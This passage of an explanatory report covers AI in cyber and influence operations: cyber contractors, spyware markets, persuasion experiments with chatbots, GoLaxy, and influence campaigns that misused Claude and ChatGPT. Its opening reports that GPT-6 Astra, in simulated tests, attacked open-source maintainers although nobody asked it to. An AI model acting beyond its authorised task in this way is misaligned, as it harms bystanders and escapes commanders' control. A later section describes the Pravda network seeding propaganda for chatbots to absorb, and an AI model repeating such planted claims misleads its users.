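These procedures depend on someone being able to describe an operation before approving it, which is difficult if an AI agent chooses how to carry it out. In simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked people who maintain open-source software although nobody had asked it to. A commander who approved an attack on one network might therefore unintentionally start an attack on an ally's network or a hospital's.

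Private companies have no such authority. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, even to retaliate, but it exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Contractors can write the tools, sell information about flaws and lend staff, while officials order the attacks. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that develops AI for attacking many targets at once. The contract is small, but it is direct evidence that the American military wants to automate such attacks.

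Contractors also create a risk that weapons will leak. Peter Williams, a former executive at Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling secret tools to a Russian broker. Trenchant develops hacking tools for the American government and its allies. China uses contractors too. Documents leaked from the company i-Soon in 2024 showed it selling hacking services to Chinese police and state security offices.

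### Spyware sellers

Spyware companies sell governments surveillance tools that few could develop alone. The best-known is NSO Group's Pegasus, made in Israel, which can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to approved government agencies, for use against criminals and terrorists. Researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians.

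The customer decides whom to spy on, and its country's law determines whether it needs a judge's permission. The export may need a license from the seller's government. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. These rules depend on the administration. In 2025 the American immigration agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with another spyware company, Paragon.

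AI could expand the spyware market or shrink it. Sellers can charge high prices because flaws in modern phones are rare, and in 2024 one broker offered up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. If models make such flaws easier to find, more companies could sell spyware to poorer governments. But Apple and Google can use the same models to fix the flaws first, so spyware would stop working sooner.

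### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An attacker needs to find only one way into a computer system, so defenders have always had to protect them all. EFF, an American digital rights group, judged in 2018 that attackers had a significant advantage, and urged armed forces to put defensive security first. Some people expect AI to change this, because a software maker can have a model search its code for flaws before selling it. One repair then protects every customer who installs it.

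Defenders may also get the best models earlier, as some did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported the operating-system flaws that Astra found, along with proposed fixes. It withheld the details while users might still be at risk.

Finding a flaw protects people only once the repair is installed on their computers, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what the flaw was. The NCSC now advises organisations to install repairs within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot repair. Hospitals and local councils often run such systems because they cannot afford replacements. AI can write the repair, but someone still has to check that it doesn't break the equipment.

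The FBI began a 90-day campaign on 30 November to help US companies, police forces and local governments prepare for AI-driven attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

The number of software flaws that companies announce each year is a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because it rises when defenders search harder.

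| What to measure | Attackers are gaining if | Defenders are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that attackers use before the maker knows of them | Their share rises | Their share falls |
| Time until an announced flaw comes under attack | Attacks begin before most users install the repair | Most users install the repair first |
| Attempted break-ins that succeed | The share rises or holds steady as attempts increase | The share falls faster than attempts increase |
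| Time until defenders notice an intruder | Intruders do damage first | Defenders remove intruders first |
| Losses in a fixed group of organisations | Losses rise | Losses fall |

Researchers would have to separate organisations that use AI for defence from those that do not, and account for richer organisations being likely to adopt it first. Many victims also never report an attack. Laboratory tests could avoid both problems. AISI said in May that it would add active defences to its simulated networks. Researchers could also compare the two sides directly by running a version of Zero Energy in which the security team had the same models and budget as the attacker.

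## AI in information warfare

Unlike malware, propaganda works only if it reaches people and changes what they think or do. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert attempt to do this. AI has made propaganda very cheap to write but has helped much less with finding readers. People who disagree about the danger mostly disagree about how much this limitation matters.

### The steps of an influence operation

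Operators usually work through five steps and repeat some of them as they learn what gets a response. They may also use material that hackers have stolen.

| Step | What operators do | What AI makes cheaper | What still costs time or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the audience | Find out what divides people and whom they trust | Sorting posts, voter records and news in many languages | Data that is not public |
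| Create personas | Invent people or news outlets | Biographies, portraits and a consistent style | Phone numbers, internet addresses and a believable history |
| Produce messages | Write posts, articles, videos and replies | Nearly all of it, including translation | Knowledge of local politics |
| Spread them | Post from fake accounts, buy advertisements, or place articles with real outlets | Scheduling posts and answering comments | Followers, advertising and access to broadcasters |
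| Measure the response | Count views and replies, then change the messages | Reading comments and writing reports | Finding out whether anyone changed their mind |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform for information warfare. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to combine census figures with millions of voter records, and targeted all 222 Malaysian constituencies on the issues of race, religion and royalty. They ran about 1,000 fake accounts on the social network X, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining the campaign. They also used Claude to rewrite real journalists' articles, which they published under invented names on their news site, Malaysia Pulse.

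One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. Artificial views make view counts an unreliable measure of a post's reach, because a client can buy a million of them without any voter seeing the post. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities.

Fake accounts are cheap. In December 2025, University of Cambridge researchers put the average price of verifying a fake American account by text message at about 26 cents. An account with a large real following is much harder to get, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) illustrates the difference it can make. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different accounts posted six of them. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from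 an account with 827 followers got 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but they came from the same model and prompt, so the accounts probably explain most of the gap.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The best evidence on AI's persuasive power comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model told to persuade them. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation.

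The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers then measured how much different changes to the AI added to its persuasiveness.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| A later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |
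| A reward model to choose each reply, on open-weight models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The figures come from separate comparisons, so they can't be added together. The reward model was a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. It raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made the Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

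This is evidence that groups that don't own the most powerful AI can also use AI for propaganda. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. A small group could run such a system more easily than build one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made, using an AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were mostly accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of settings.

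The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that produces as many factual claims as possible apparently runs short of true ones.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Unlike the 2025 experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

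AI beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

Speed explains much of the result. The AI averaged 294 words per message and wrote each in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Its advantage might therefore be smaller in short posts or spoken conversation, which the experiments didn't test.

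In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence, so the effect extended beyond questionnaire answers to donations.

Five to ten months after people talked to AI, the shift in their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new decision to donate.

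### From an experiment to an electorate

To estimate what such an effect could do in an election, multiply the number of voters by the share who have the conversation, by the effect, and by the part of the effect that lasts. Suppose that a country has 10 million voters and a foreign state gets 1% of them to talk to its chatbot. The immediate result is

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.129 = 12,900 people won over

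This assumes that a shift of one point wins one more supporter for every 100 people. If 1.9 of the 12.9 points remain by election day, the number falls to

12,900 × (1.9 ÷ 12.9) = 1,900

That is 0.019% of the electorate. The researchers' margin of error for the lasting effect, 0.4 to 3.3 points, gives a range of 400 to 3,300 people.

| Who runs the chatbot | Share of voters it talks to (assumed) | Won over at once | Still won over months later |
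|---|---|---|---|
| A fake network with few followers | 0.01% | 129 | 19 |
| A well-funded foreign campaign | 1% | 12,900 | 1,900 |
| A developer whose chatbot half the voters use | 50% | 645,000 | 95,000 |

Reach varies by a factor of 5,000 in the table, while the AI was less than twice as persuasive as the elite debaters. A larger audience would therefore help a propagandist far more than a better model.

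The real numbers would probably be lower, because participants were paid to take part and half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Few people would spend that long arguing with a stranger's account. Votes are also harder to change than opinions on a policy. A team led by Hause Lin reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, less than a third of the 12.9 points used here.

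However, a campaign could talk to people in the last week, before the effect fades, or talk to them repeatedly. Some elections are also very close. A margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidential election of 2000. But an opponent with the same tools could cancel part of the gain.

### GoLaxy and China's contractors

Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy show in unusual detail how a contractor plans to use AI for propaganda. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed the documents' existence in August 2025, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security keeps them in an open archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. They total 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

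An institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Goldstein and Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that, according to documents, it had worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it. GoLaxy's Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, is meant to study social media profiles and produce posts tailored to each person. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that the company had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 political figures.

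GoLaxy apparently ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Firstpost reported that observers had not yet seen one aimed directly at the United States. The company says it mainly uses open-source data and does not specifically collect data on American officials. After the disclosure, it deleted website references to its work with the Chinese government, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda*.

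In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), Benson said that cost, scale and human labour no longer limited the reach of propaganda. GoLaxy's documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to do and whom it studied, but much weaker evidence of its reach, since a company has an incentive to make its own product sound effective.

Another Chinese operation also suggests that human labour still matters. In 2025 a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI concluded from these reports that the effort used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own computers.

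The same person asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister, but the model refused. Within weeks the person asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube, none with more than four views, and a cartoon with 108 views. According to the person's report, social networks had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

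Private companies do much of the Chinese state's information warfare work. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) explains that the Communist Party thought it needed technology its own institutions could not provide, and that commercial firms are now part of its system of censorship, surveillance and propaganda. China's government can therefore direct an operation without developing the AI or employing the people who run it.

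### Operations that used Claude and ChatGPT

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported influence operations from many countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. That year, Anthropic disclosed a service that used Claude to manage hundreds of political personas in at least four campaigns. According to Candid.Technology, its operators set up the fake accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots.

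Both companies measure reach on the Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories, up to Six, mean it spread more widely. The table gives examples from 2026, with the companies' own judgements of who was responsible.

| Operator | What AI did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts, and scored staff on their articles | Four |
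| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | Three |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote testimony for a UN session and files on critics | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented at least 300 false stories | Three |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
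| A Kenyan marketer | Wrote political tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| A Chinese technology company working for provincial governments | Wrote comments against American data centres | One |

The operations reached the most people through outlets that already had an audience. The Central African station, which the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group created in 2017, broadcasts on FM radio. In another Russian operation, real African news sites published articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. These sites gave the articles readers that the operation's own Facebook pages had failed to attract.

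The categories measure how far material spread, and an operation can reach Category Three with hardly any readers. Anthropic gave that rating to the Bangladeshi operation because its videos appeared on several platforms, though the company found no evidence of a wider audience.

The sample is also biased. Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience, which makes them look less effective. Neither company can see propagandists who run open-weight models on their own computers, and these may include the more careful ones.

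OpenAI also has a commercial interest in one of the cases. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the Chinese comments against data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. The company acknowledges that the campaign exploited existing worries about electricity prices and got little or no response, so the case is poor evidence that American opposition to data centres comes from China.

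Hiring a firm hides the client's identity. Anthropic found that LKM's sites took different political positions in different countries, apparently to suit its customers, but could not identify them. The Kenyan marketer used the same method for shops as for politicians. Rybar's most ambitious plan, for work in Africa, had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, which a political party or a large company could afford as easily as a state.

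### Text written for chatbots

Some Russian propaganda may be meant for AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, but the network could still reach people through chatbots, because a developer may collect its pages as training data or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web.

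NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of their answers and cited the network in 8%, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

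Part of the difference arises because NewsGuard included leading questions and some that imitated a propagandist. NewsGuard also sells data to AI developers who want to avoid such errors. An ordinary user's risk is probably closer to the lower figure. The problem is likely to be worst in less widely used languages and in the first hours after an event, because a chatbot has few other pages to use in those cases.

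### The Pentagon's covert campaigns

The American military has run covert influence operations too. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the military had used fake accounts, beginning in 2020, to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine at a time when the Philippines had few alternatives. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the fake accounts. Their slogan was Tagalog for "China is the virus". The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where the military used fake accounts to tell Muslims that the vaccine might contain pork gelatin.

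A senior Pentagon official acknowledged the campaign to Reuters. Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of it. Vaccination in the Philippines was slow, but shortages and an earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine also contributed.

Other American operations seem to have had little effect. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University and the company Graphika studied a pro-Western network that used AI-generated faces for some of its personas. Most of its posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military.

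In August 2025 The Intercept published a document listing technologies that the Pentagon's Special Operations Command wanted, including AI agents to increase the scale of influence operations abroad and "suppress dissenting arguments". The document is evidence of intent, but no public evidence shows that the command has used such a system.

### Who gains from behavioural data

Some writers on AI safety expect intelligence services and the largest platforms to gain far more from AI than ordinary propagandists, because they hold data on people's behaviour. A platform records what people watch, how long they stay and what they do next. It can show different posts to different groups and keep whatever works, without needing to know why. The same process could find the sequence of posts that moves a certain kind of person towards an opinion. Intelligence services could get the data by law, by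 theft or through a partnership, and each has a reason to try if it thinks its rivals will.

In a 2010 experiment, Facebook showed 61 million American users a message about voting on the day of the congressional elections. People who also saw pictures of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no message. The effect on each person was small, but the message reached so many people in a day that the researchers estimated it produced about 340,000 extra votes, including those of friends who were influenced indirectly.

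The evidence that personal data makes an argument more persuasive is weaker. In the 2025 experiments, information about the participant added less than half a point. Platforms have far more data than the researchers gave their models, but they mostly observe clicks and viewing time, which are poor measures of belief. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Facebook and Instagram users whose feeds were chronological for three months showed no detectable change in political attitudes. But in a 2025 experiment on X, changing how much hostile political content people saw for ten days shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100.

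A platform's main advantage may be control over what people see rather than a secret understanding of their minds. Governments take that control seriously. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, although officials had presented no public evidence that China had manipulated what Americans saw on it.

Frontier developers may be acquiring the same kind of control, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could influence a contest by choosing which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That one edit affected the whole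 service, but it was so clumsy that users noticed within hours. A gradual change in emphasis would be much harder to detect.

No public evidence shows that an intelligence service has combined behavioural data and AI to steer a population in the way these writers fear. GoLaxy's plans come closest. The argument depends mostly on motive and opportunity. Secrecy could explain the lack of evidence, but so could the difficulty of making such a system work.

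### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. In their view, people who want false stories can already find more than they could read, so extra supply changes little. They expected higher-quality misinformation to have little effect too, because existing misinformation already convinces people inclined to believe it. They also doubted that personalised messages would work much better than ordinary ones.

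Earlier research on elections supports this caution. A 2023 study of Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and that exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. It found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and concluded that contact and advertising in general elections had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose.

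The doubt about personalisation has held up well, and the low reach of most known operations fits the argument about supply. The argument about quality now looks weaker because it concerned posts and articles. The later experiments showed that conversation persuades much better, and covert accounts can now hold any number of conversations. AI also helps with the older kind of propaganda. A 2025 study of a Russian-linked news site found that it published more after adopting AI, and that its articles remained as persuasive as before.

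There is strong evidence that states and their contractors use AI for propaganda, and that chatbots can change the opinions of people who agree to talk to them. There is no good evidence that an AI-run operation has decided an election. That would be hard to prove even if it had happened, because researchers cannot rerun the election without the operation.

Some operations need only a few victims, though both sides of this dispute mostly discuss mass persuasion. The Chinese operators whose reports OpenAI saw claimed to have spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. They also said they had provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account.

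Anthropic found that supporters of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had used Claude in an even more targeted way. They had it read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and talk politics with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also kept profiles of people in Iran that recorded their political views and previous arrests, which could endanger them if the files leaked.
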